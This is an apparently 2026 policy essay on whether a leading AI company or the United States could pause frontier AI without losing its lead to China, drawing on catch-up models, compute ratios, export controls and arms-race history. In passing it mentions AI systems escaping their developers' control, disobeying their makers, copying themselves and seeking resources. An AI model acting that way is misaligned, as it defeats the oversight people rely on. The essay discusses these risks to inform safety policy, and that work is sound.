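A leader that slows down keeps its lead only if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example with a gap of 6 points, the follower's own research adds 0.2 points a month. A leader that advances by 0.5 a month keeps its lead, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows, and the gap settles at 2.25 points. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with 12 from the original gap. If the leader instead advances by only 0.1 a month, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

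In Gan's main scenario, a leader at full speed uses half its compute for research that makes AI more capable, and it can cut that share to 0.86 percent without losing the lead. At 0.5 percent, it falls behind after about 20 months. The minimum is so low because the follower has so little compute. By the same formula, a leader with 16 times the follower's compute would need to keep about 3 percent for research, and one with 3.5 times as much would need about 14 percent. In each case the leader has to match the amount of compute the follower uses for research, which is a small share of the leader's total when its advantage is large.

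A follower that catches up does not necessarily win, either. Gan considers a leader that halts for 36 months while its rival keeps going. The rival passes the leader but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and still finishes the race first, in month 39.6. That result also depends on the follower being a poor researcher, and a rival might use its temporary lead before the leader could recover.

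The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. Gan's scenario covers a race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both sides race, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is 80 percent. A 12-month halt by the leader, used for safety research, lowers it to 29 percent. A rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high raises it to 97 percent, because the rule takes effect late in the race and lets a less careful follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

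The benefit of the 12-month halt depends on the leader's eventual success ending the danger from the follower's project. If that project remains dangerous, the halt lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI scores American and Chinese models on its index and measures how long China takes to match each American advance. In data from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The scores are imprecise. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, with a confidence interval of 141.0 to 147.2. That interval covers about three months of progress at the pace of early 2026, when eight points corresponded to four months.

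Most other estimates are close to this one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, puts the lag at only two to three months, less than the smallest lag in Epoch's data. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

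Epoch dates models by their public release, which leaves out the time companies hold them back. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds a personal estimate of about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. That correction could shrink or reverse, because Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

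### What compute predicts

IFP estimated the lead from compute instead of test results. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese companies, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months.

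Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if they all count equally. This rate is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years, but at IFP's rate it would be worth about 11 months.

IFP attributes the difference between 13 months and the observed lag to distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this as putting questions to one model and training another on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models or with permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of doing it without permission. IFP estimates that such copying recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months.

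That leaves a lag very close to the one Epoch observed, but the match is weaker support than it seems. IFP had little evidence, mainly results such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. If unreleased models raise the true lag to nine months, copying and all other diffusion can account for only four months. IFP's half is also a different quantity from Gan's 81 percent, because it is a share of the lead in months, while Gan's figure is a share of the follower's monthly progress.

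ChinaTalk argues that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to benefit from being behind. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks as the leader for far less. It can also hire people, read papers and steal secrets.

Knowing that something works also helps rivals catch up. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

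The Chinese company Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. If Chinese researchers get more out of each chip than Americans do, they will catch a halted leader sooner than you would expect from their compute. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why companies with fewer chips should find better methods faster. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and China's best ideas spread to American companies too.

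### Why the compute ratios differ

Parrack's 9-to-1 ratio covers all the AI compute in the two countries, including the chips that serve customers. IFP's 16-to-1 ratio covers only the companies that build the most capable models. If both are right, the leading American companies have a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese companies have of theirs. The two ratios are easy to mix up, and 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the countries.

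The ratio of the two countries' total compute is the better guide to how many AI workers each could deploy, but who builds the next model first depends on how much compute a single project can gather. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, but noted that even American companies used only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. A country with far less total compute can therefore still have enough for a competitive training run.

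Parrack also compares one leading American company with a Chinese counterpart and gets a ratio of only about 3.5 to 1. The choice of counterpart may explain much of the difference from IFP's figure, because compute is spread very unevenly among Chinese companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models.

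All of these ratios assume that Chinese compute stays divided. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If China put all of its compute into one project while American compute remained split equally among five companies, each company would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project, instead of nine times. In Gan's model, a follower that strong and six months behind would catch up with a halted leader in only about six months.

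If China pooled all its compute, it would have none left to run AI for its customers, so half is a more plausible upper limit. Parrack estimates that each American frontier company could match that half with a small fraction of its own compute. If there were five equal companies, each would need 28 percent. A company that slows down could devote that much to keeping pace, but one that halts could not. Pooling would also be slow and awkward, since the chips belong to rival companies, some are abroad, and Nvidia and Chinese chips need different software.

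### Capping research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares how a research cap and longer release delays would affect the American lead. At IFP's exchange rate, halving a company's research compute would set it back a little over three months, so a leader seven months ahead would still be ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. But if the cap held American research compute at a fixed amount while Chinese compute kept growing, the United States would lose another three months each time Chinese compute doubled.

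American companies may be able to delay releasing their models without losing any of their lead over Chinese companies. Suppose copying and similar shortcuts save Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. The Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Americans would wait longer for new products, but the real gap between the countries would stay about the same and might even grow.

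The ranking is different for safety, because delaying a release doesn't stop a system from escaping control inside the company that built it. A delay also protects the lead only if the unreleased models stay secret.

A leader that halts its research but keeps selling its best model makes no progress, while its rivals can still copy everything it has. If it wants the halt to last, it has a reason to restrict access to that model as well.

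### Making the lead last longer

Amodei would respond to a short lead by lengthening it, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, likewise favors a longer American lead to allow more time for managing risks. The main tools are export controls, limits on copying, and better security. In Gan's scenario, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. Gan does not consider what these measures would cost or whether they would work.

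A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for overseas data centers that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already doing so need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Since 2024, Chinese companies had got around the ban on buying the best chips by using them in other countries. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

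If the United States cut off both sources completely, China would lose about 45 percent of its compute. At IFP's exchange rate, that would add just under three months to the American lead. In Gan's model, it would slow the follower's own research by about a quarter and add a month and a half to the catch-up time. Either delay would be useful, but neither would extend a halt from months to years.

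Some companies would suffer much more than average. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The largest companies have stockpiles and first claim on the best Chinese chips. Mint also mentions ways around the rule, such as middlemen who lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and many less advanced Nvidia chips said to be in Hong Kong.

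The controls could also fail if China learns to make enough good chips itself. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because only the Dutch company ASML can make the most advanced chipmaking machines. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chinese chipmaking would matter much more to a halt that lasted into the 2030s than to one in 2027.

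Limits on copying take effect sooner. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to slow Chinese companies' updates between flagship models, whereas losing computing power would delay the flagships. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who harvest answers. Anthropic reports early evidence that this cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. One source told The Business Times that such safeguards were partly to blame for the delay of GLM-5.5, the next flagship of the Chinese company Z.ai.

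Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and ChinaTalk describes several. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

Programming is especially hard to protect from copying. The user sees the code and most of the steps the model takes, and a rival can check whether the code works by running it. Programming is also the skill that helps most in building the next generation of AI. Interconnected argues that the big Chinese technology companies may need copying less than the startups do, because they have plenty of their own data. If so, the limits would hurt them less.

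Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, claims that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to IFP's estimate of 13 months if China cannot copy. A 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of more than 150 to 1 at IFP's rate for converting compute into lead time, but only 10 or 100 to 1 at Astral Codex Ten's.

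Better security matters because a spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can close the whole capability gap in a day. In Gan's equation, knowledge leaks out gradually. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and says the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. He lists time to improve security as one benefit of pacing.

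Theft is a greater danger to a leader that has halted, because it is no longer building better models that would soon make the stolen one out of date. The thief catches up with the leader, and any further research puts the thief ahead. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model widely and enough skill to build the next one.

### How large a lead would be enough

People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, that they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that the answer is "the larger, the better."

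She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Tests have consistently shown China months behind, yet people still describe it as catching up or about to win. These people point to other Chinese strengths that, in her view, matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn the surplus into computing power. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese and American companies train their models on largely the same internet, so data gives China little advantage. She argues that as long as people's fear of China doesn't depend on the size of the lead, they can always argue for getting ahead first instead of slowing down.

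Her criticism is fair, but the question can be answered once we know what the lead is for. A leader that wants to halt and stay ahead needs its rival to take longer to catch up than the halt lasts. With a lag of six to nine months and a compute advantage between 3.5 and 16 to 1, Gan's model suggests the rival would catch up in between about seven months and a little over a year. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. Under the most favorable of these assumptions, the present lead might just cover a complete halt of one year, but would not cover two. A leader that slowed down instead and kept matching its rival's research could take longer.

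If the work takes many years, as Lifland expects, export controls and better security could not produce a long enough lead. Trying to build one may also do harm if a growing American lead makes China more afraid of how the United States will use it.

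## Why a rival may answer a halt with a crash program

A rival that could catch up with a halted leader must still decide whether a crash program is worth starting. Crash programs are expensive. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares AI with the weapons races of the 1940s and 1950s, puts the Manhattan Project's cost in its peak year at 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $84 billion a year today. A crash program also takes engineers and equipment away from other work, and it may frighten the leader into starting again.

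A halt could still persuade a rival government to start a crash program. The government might think it can now take the lead, suspect that the halt is a cover for secret work, or learn from the halt that AI is more powerful than it had thought. People who warn against halting often fail to distinguish these reasons, which depend on different beliefs, and a measure that removes one can strengthen another.

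### Opportunity, disbelief and alarm

The chance to overtake the leader motivates a rival only if it believes the halt is real. The rival must also think that the halt will last long enough for a crash program to succeed, that coming first is worth the effort, and that the leader won't restart when it sees the gap closing. These things are hard to believe about a leader that still has its chips, staff and unfinished research. In Gan's scenario, such a leader finishes first even after halting for 36 months. A rival that expects the leader to resume in time to win has little to gain from a crash program. It would also have less reason to race if it thought a narrow lead would not let anyone dominate the others.

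A rival will doubt the halt only if it thinks the leader can hide frontier research and has a motive for pretending to stop. Announcements don't settle that doubt, because a leader that was cheating would make the same ones. The rival needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as inspectors in the data centers, chips sold off or committed to serving customers, and well-known researchers leaving for other work.

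A government that has not yet understood what AI can do will learn something when a company gives up revenue because its own product frightens it. What the government learns depends on why the company stopped. If the company says its system was too powerful, a rival will want one like it, but if the company shows that its system disobeyed its makers, the rival has a reason to be careful with its own. Amodei's September essay conveyed both messages by warning about military domination and rogue agents.

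A leader that halts cannot easily convince rivals that it has really stopped while also discouraging them from trying to overtake it. If it sells its chips and disperses its staff, the halt is believable, but a rival has more reason to think it can win. If it stays ready to restart, rivals have less reason to try to overtake it, but it looks much like a leader that never stopped.

### The race for the atomic bomb

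Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. He and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to know what foreign physicists thought of it. He found no response in the journals, and he saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

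Flyorov was right to take the Americans' silence for secrecy. American physicists had begun to withhold their fission papers in 1940 to avoid helping Germany. His letter shows that a rival scientist may draw this conclusion, but it can't show that a rival would misread a real halt, because nobody had halted. The letter also didn't lead to a crash program. In 1941, Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb, and it is unclear whether Stalin read the letter. Moscow approved a project in September 1942, but it stayed small for three years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's importance until the United States used it.

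The Soviet crash program began on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a committee that could demand almost any people and materials it needed. According to a second-hand account that Holloway cites, Stalin told the project's leaders that Hiroshima had upset the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The Soviets first tested a bomb four years later, and *Are you really in a race?* attributes that speed to espionage.

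Stalin was clearly alarmed, but by a bomb that had destroyed a city. He had received reports of the American project for years without reacting on that scale. If AI is similar, a public demonstration of a very powerful system would be more likely to start a crash program than news that a company had stopped developing one. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* predicts that if the United States reached human-level AI first and showed it off, Xi would declare a national emergency and China would begin racing. A leading project that keeps going therefore also risks alarming rivals, probably more than one that halts.

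The Americans had entered their own race because they feared a German bomb. Leo Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to act in 1939. His fear was reasonable, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. But in June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale program. As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labor and materials for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading physicist, also could not assure them that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

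German restraint was not meant to reassure anybody, and it did not slow the Americans, who did not know about it. In late 1944 an American scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The discovery made little difference. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory once he learned that there was no German bomb, but almost all of his colleagues carried on. By then the United States also wanted the bomb for the war against Japan and for its coming rivalry with the Soviet Union. Proof that a leader has halted may therefore come too late if the rival already has other reasons to continue its program.

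American officials made a similar mistake about missiles in the late 1950s. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had decided against a rapid build-up in 1958, but he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, so his restraint did not lead the United States to hold back. Governments also underestimate their rivals. According to the same essay, the United States had expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

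### A renunciation that Moscow did not believe

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest historical match to the outcome that critics of a halt fear. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks and closed its program. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to beliefs in Moscow that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat.

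Moscow had reasons to doubt that the United States had stopped. The treaty provided no inspections, so the United States had no accepted way to prove it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret program. If so, the United States helped persuade Moscow that it had not stopped.

Fear was only one of the motives for the Soviet program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted genetic engineering to Soviet leaders as a source of new weapons. Military money would also help rebuild Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind under Stalin. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so Nixon's decision did not start its program. Nobody knows whether Moscow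 would have built less if the Americans had carried on, and an open American program might have given Ovchinnikov an even better argument for new weapons.

The case shows that a rival can respond to a real and public halt by expanding its own program. It is weaker evidence that the halt caused the expansion. The United States also lost little, because it could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A country that halted its AI development might have no comparable deterrent if AI turned out to be decisive.

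### Restraint that rivals matched

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both were about to begin their own tests and went ahead with them, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. A joint halt was more successful. The Americans and British suspended their tests on October 31, as treaty talks opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more in early November. None of the three tested again for almost three years, even though they had no treaty or inspectors.

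The moratorium weakened well before it ended. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was no longer bound by it, though he promised to give notice before any test. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In the summer of 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev decided to resume testing over the objections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Khrushchev blamed the French tests and Western threats, but his weapons designers also had new bombs to test, and the United States was well ahead in nuclear forces.

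The first Soviet test took place on September 1, days after the announcement. More than 50 others followed in little over two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The Soviet Union could not have organized such a series in a few days. It had prepared a breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development, during the talks in Geneva. The United States began testing underground within two weeks but could not start a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. That March, Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside the country doing the testing.

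The cuts of 1991 went further. On September 27, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries retired thousands of weapons without a treaty. Both leaders had their own reasons for the cuts. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup, and neither wanted small, portable nuclear weapons to end up with rebels or thieves. The collapse of the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had also removed most of the weapons' military purpose. According to the United States, Russia later kept more of these weapons than it had promised.

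### What separates these cases

Governments seem more willing to match a rival's restraint when they would still be safe if the rival cheated. In 1958 and 1991 both sides had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If one side had cheated, the other would have lost an advantage but probably not a war. By contrast, in 1945 Stalin had no bomb and the United States did, and in the early 1970s Soviet leaders thought they might be missing a revolution in biology.

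Restraint also worked better when the other side could see it and was invited to reciprocate. Countries could detect large nuclear tests from a distance, and Bush said publicly what he was giving up and what he wanted in return. Germany kept its decision secret, Khrushchev hid his restraint behind a boast, and Moscow could not verify Nixon's. Gorbachev also shared the fear that led to the American cuts, and that shared fear may have mattered more than anything Bush offered.

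These differences all point the same way, so the cases cannot show which of them mattered most. The cases are also few. Flyorov's letter and Hiroshima involved no halt, and Germany did not announce its decision, which leaves Nixon's renunciation as the only public halt that a rival answered with a large program. People also remember arms races better than the weapons that two governments quietly decided not to build. The history shows that opportunity, disbelief and alarm can all motivate governments, but not how often a halt would create these motives.

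AI resembles the biological case in worrying ways. The technology is new, both governments expect a great deal from it, the follower is behind, and outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside a data center. Whether AI also resembles the 1991 case depends on whether the two governments share a fear of losing control.

### How Beijing answered the calls for pacing

Chinese officials and state media mostly reacted to the September 2026 calls with disbelief. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and preserve American dominance through a "silent AI Cold War". Another *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow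 down while it keeps running.

Enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a *Guardian* report, cites a similar explanation from Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia. He said Beijing regards AI as a core part of national sovereignty and sees the calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

A Chinese official need not be paranoid to reach this conclusion, because Amodei also asked in his essay for tighter controls on chips for China and for democracies to have the largest possible lead. The controls would reduce China's opportunity to exploit a slowdown, but they also make the slowdown look like part of a plan to keep China behind.

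The reaction does not show how China would respond to a halt, though, because no national halt took place. Trump rejected the idea within days, and the slowdown remained a matter for individual companies. Chinese commentators doubted the proposal, and as a prediction of American policy, their doubt was correct.

Chinese officials do not share Trump's view of the danger. Xi told a conference in July that AI must always remain under human control, although he then criticized countries that stretch the idea of national security, a reference to American chip controls. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), China's internet regulator warned in its 2025 safety framework that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The next version, published two days after Amodei's essay, also covers autonomous agents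 and still-hypothetical systems that improve themselves. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia told the *Guardian* that the Chinese government and Amodei agree on more than people assume.

But that same weekend China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A government that fears foreign enemies will use AI against its rule has a reason to catch up quickly, even if it also fears losing control of the technology.

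Three months later, the position had changed little. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace rather than powerful people with their own interests. By then, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had been a real competitive setback.

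Gao did support restrictions on systems that might exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, a position close to the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November. Gong called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Nobody at the forum is reported to have urged China to exploit the American companies' slowdown, but a government planning to do so would be unlikely to announce it at a conference.

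### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Some evidence that China is racing is recent and fairly direct. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. In August 2026, Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on the Touch High Project, an attempt to build AI that improves itself.

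The state is also putting great effort into chips. Xi told the Politburo in January that China must "adopt extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security has a special team that answers directly to Chen Yixin, gathers intelligence on chips and helps companies smuggle them. The campaign has run for at least two years, according to foreign officials who spoke anonymously.

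In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They argue that the world was not yet in such a race, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known investments suggested it was racing to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to limited resources and government policy, and describes them as competing along other lines of progress.

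Some of this evidence is dated, because the 2025 studies predate the reaction to Mythos and Tang's project, and Chinese companies have begun to keep some of their best models to themselves. On the other side, Xi's "extraordinary measures" targeted technologies that foreign countries can withhold from China, and a government might want its own chips for many reasons besides superintelligence. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI systems make decisions. Some Chinese engineers told the reporters that the technology was still too immature to make an existential threat a pressing concern. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

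There is good evidence that the Chinese state is determined to catch up and that one company openly pursues self-improving AI, but much less evidence of a national sprint to superintelligence. For a leader considering a halt, this difference would matter only once China had caught up. Even if China wanted only equality, it would still advance to the level where the leader had stopped, and until then it would look the same as if it meant to go further.

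The response to Mythos supports the idea of alarm, but it was a response to a new product, not to a halt. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes an earlier example of a release spurring a rival. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked, but releasing it in September 2024 showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a rival model four months later. In both cases the leader gave its followers a target by moving ahead. A leader that halted would set no new targets, though rivals could still pursue the last one.

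### What a crash program can do without chips

A crash program uses extra money to speed up development, and chips are the part of AI development where extra money helps China least. IFP estimates that almost half of China's compute has come from smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, and the American rule of November 2026 threatens the rented part. *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and that the head of Alibaba has said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years.

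Domestic factories cannot fill the gap quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. South Korean companies began shipping HBM3 in 2022. China also lacks the machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send one there, according to Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*.

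A Chinese leader who ordered a crash program in 2027 could pool existing chips, move engineers to one project, and step up spying on American companies, but he could not double the supply of chips by decree. A chip shortage might even make it easier to concentrate work in one project. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need regular new models to attract investors, so if they stall for lack of compute, a government offering chips could ask for a great deal in return.

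The Soviet atomic program is a reason not to rely too heavily on a rival's shortage of chips. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to take far longer than the four years it needed to build a bomb, partly because he thought it had too little uranium. It found more in occupied Germany and Eastern Europe. Advanced chipmaking is much harder to seize or improvise than a uranium mine, because it depends on specialized suppliers in many countries. But stolen model weights would spare a rival much of the cost of training, and DeepSeek has trained strong models with far less computing power than its American competitors.

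American export controls make a Chinese crash program in AI slower, but they also give China more reason to attempt one. China already has something like a crash program for chips, which began as a response to the controls. The Communist Party commission that coordinates its work on critical technologies dates from 2023, not long after the United States began banning exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

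### Whether holding back makes a rival less likely to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, contrary to the usual view, that if a country refrains from racing, its opponents are "substantially less likely to race". They reason that a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too or be dominated, and may lead them to conclude, wrongly, that joint restraint is impossible. They also argue that a country that holds back has more ways to influence its rivals, through cooperation and perhaps through deterrence. They take no position on how to respond to an opponent that is certain to race regardless, because they do not think one exists.

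Arbel and Tokson make the related point that when a government calls AI development a race, its rivals read its investments as a threat and respond with their own. The first government then treats this response as proof that the race was real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with payoffs that show it depends on the claim about rivals. They start with values that a supporter of racing might accept, then lower two of them because racing is dangerous and because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

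| What the two countries do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with the changed values, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country with any doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore do better to race, unless holding back made the rival less likely to race.

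The numbers can also be used to calculate how strong that influence would have to be. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race if one's own country does. With the changed payoffs, racing is then worth 1.2 on average, and holding back is better if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to below 60 percent. With the original payoffs, holding back has to reduce that chance to below about 27 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their figures only to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are illustrations. They add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.

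The strongest reply is that this argument covers only rivals who race out of fear, and a follower may have other motives. Chinese leaders want AI for economic growth, national power and independence from American technology. An American halt would remove none of these motives and would make first place easier to reach. Amodei's limit on pacing assumes such a rival, one that keeps its speed whatever the leader does. Even a frightened rival may not believe that the leader's restraint is real, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. A country that wrongly trusts its rival may also lose a lead it can't recover, whereas one that races unnecessarily can still slow down later if it has avoided a catastrophe.

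This reply is convincing against a long and complete halt by one country, but weaker against milder restraint. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing, a country that slows down for safety while staying ahead is not racing, and it gives its rival little opportunity. Their argument therefore supports slowing down in this way better than it supports stopping altogether. The claim that racing can be reversed is also doubtful, since the Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it was gone.

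We can still only guess how American restraint would affect China's choices, because the September proposal never became American policy. A better test would be a limited American slowdown that China could observe, with a public request for a specific step in return, like the one Bush made in 1991. If China ignored it, the United States would have lost a few months of its lead and learned something about its rival. The risk would be greatest if the Chinese government privately thought those few months were all it needed.

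## Why one company rarely pauses alone

Trump's refusal left any slowdown in 2026 to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work that year, mostly for only weeks, and each then asked for rules that would restrict their competitors too.

### What a pause costs a company

Every week that a company holds back, its rivals may release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, gives this as the reason nobody wants to slow down first, even if everybody agrees that a slowdown would make AI safer. The companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses must also keep paying for its chips and staff.

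A pause sets a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Rodriguez estimates that a company pausing for a month today would fall about a month behind, but that the same pause could put it several months behind if a rival had automated all of its research.

Still, a company doesn't have to fear an armed attack, and one that falls six months behind can keep selling its older models. It also shares a government with most of its closest rivals, and that government can give orders to all of them at once, while no authority can give orders to both the United States and China.

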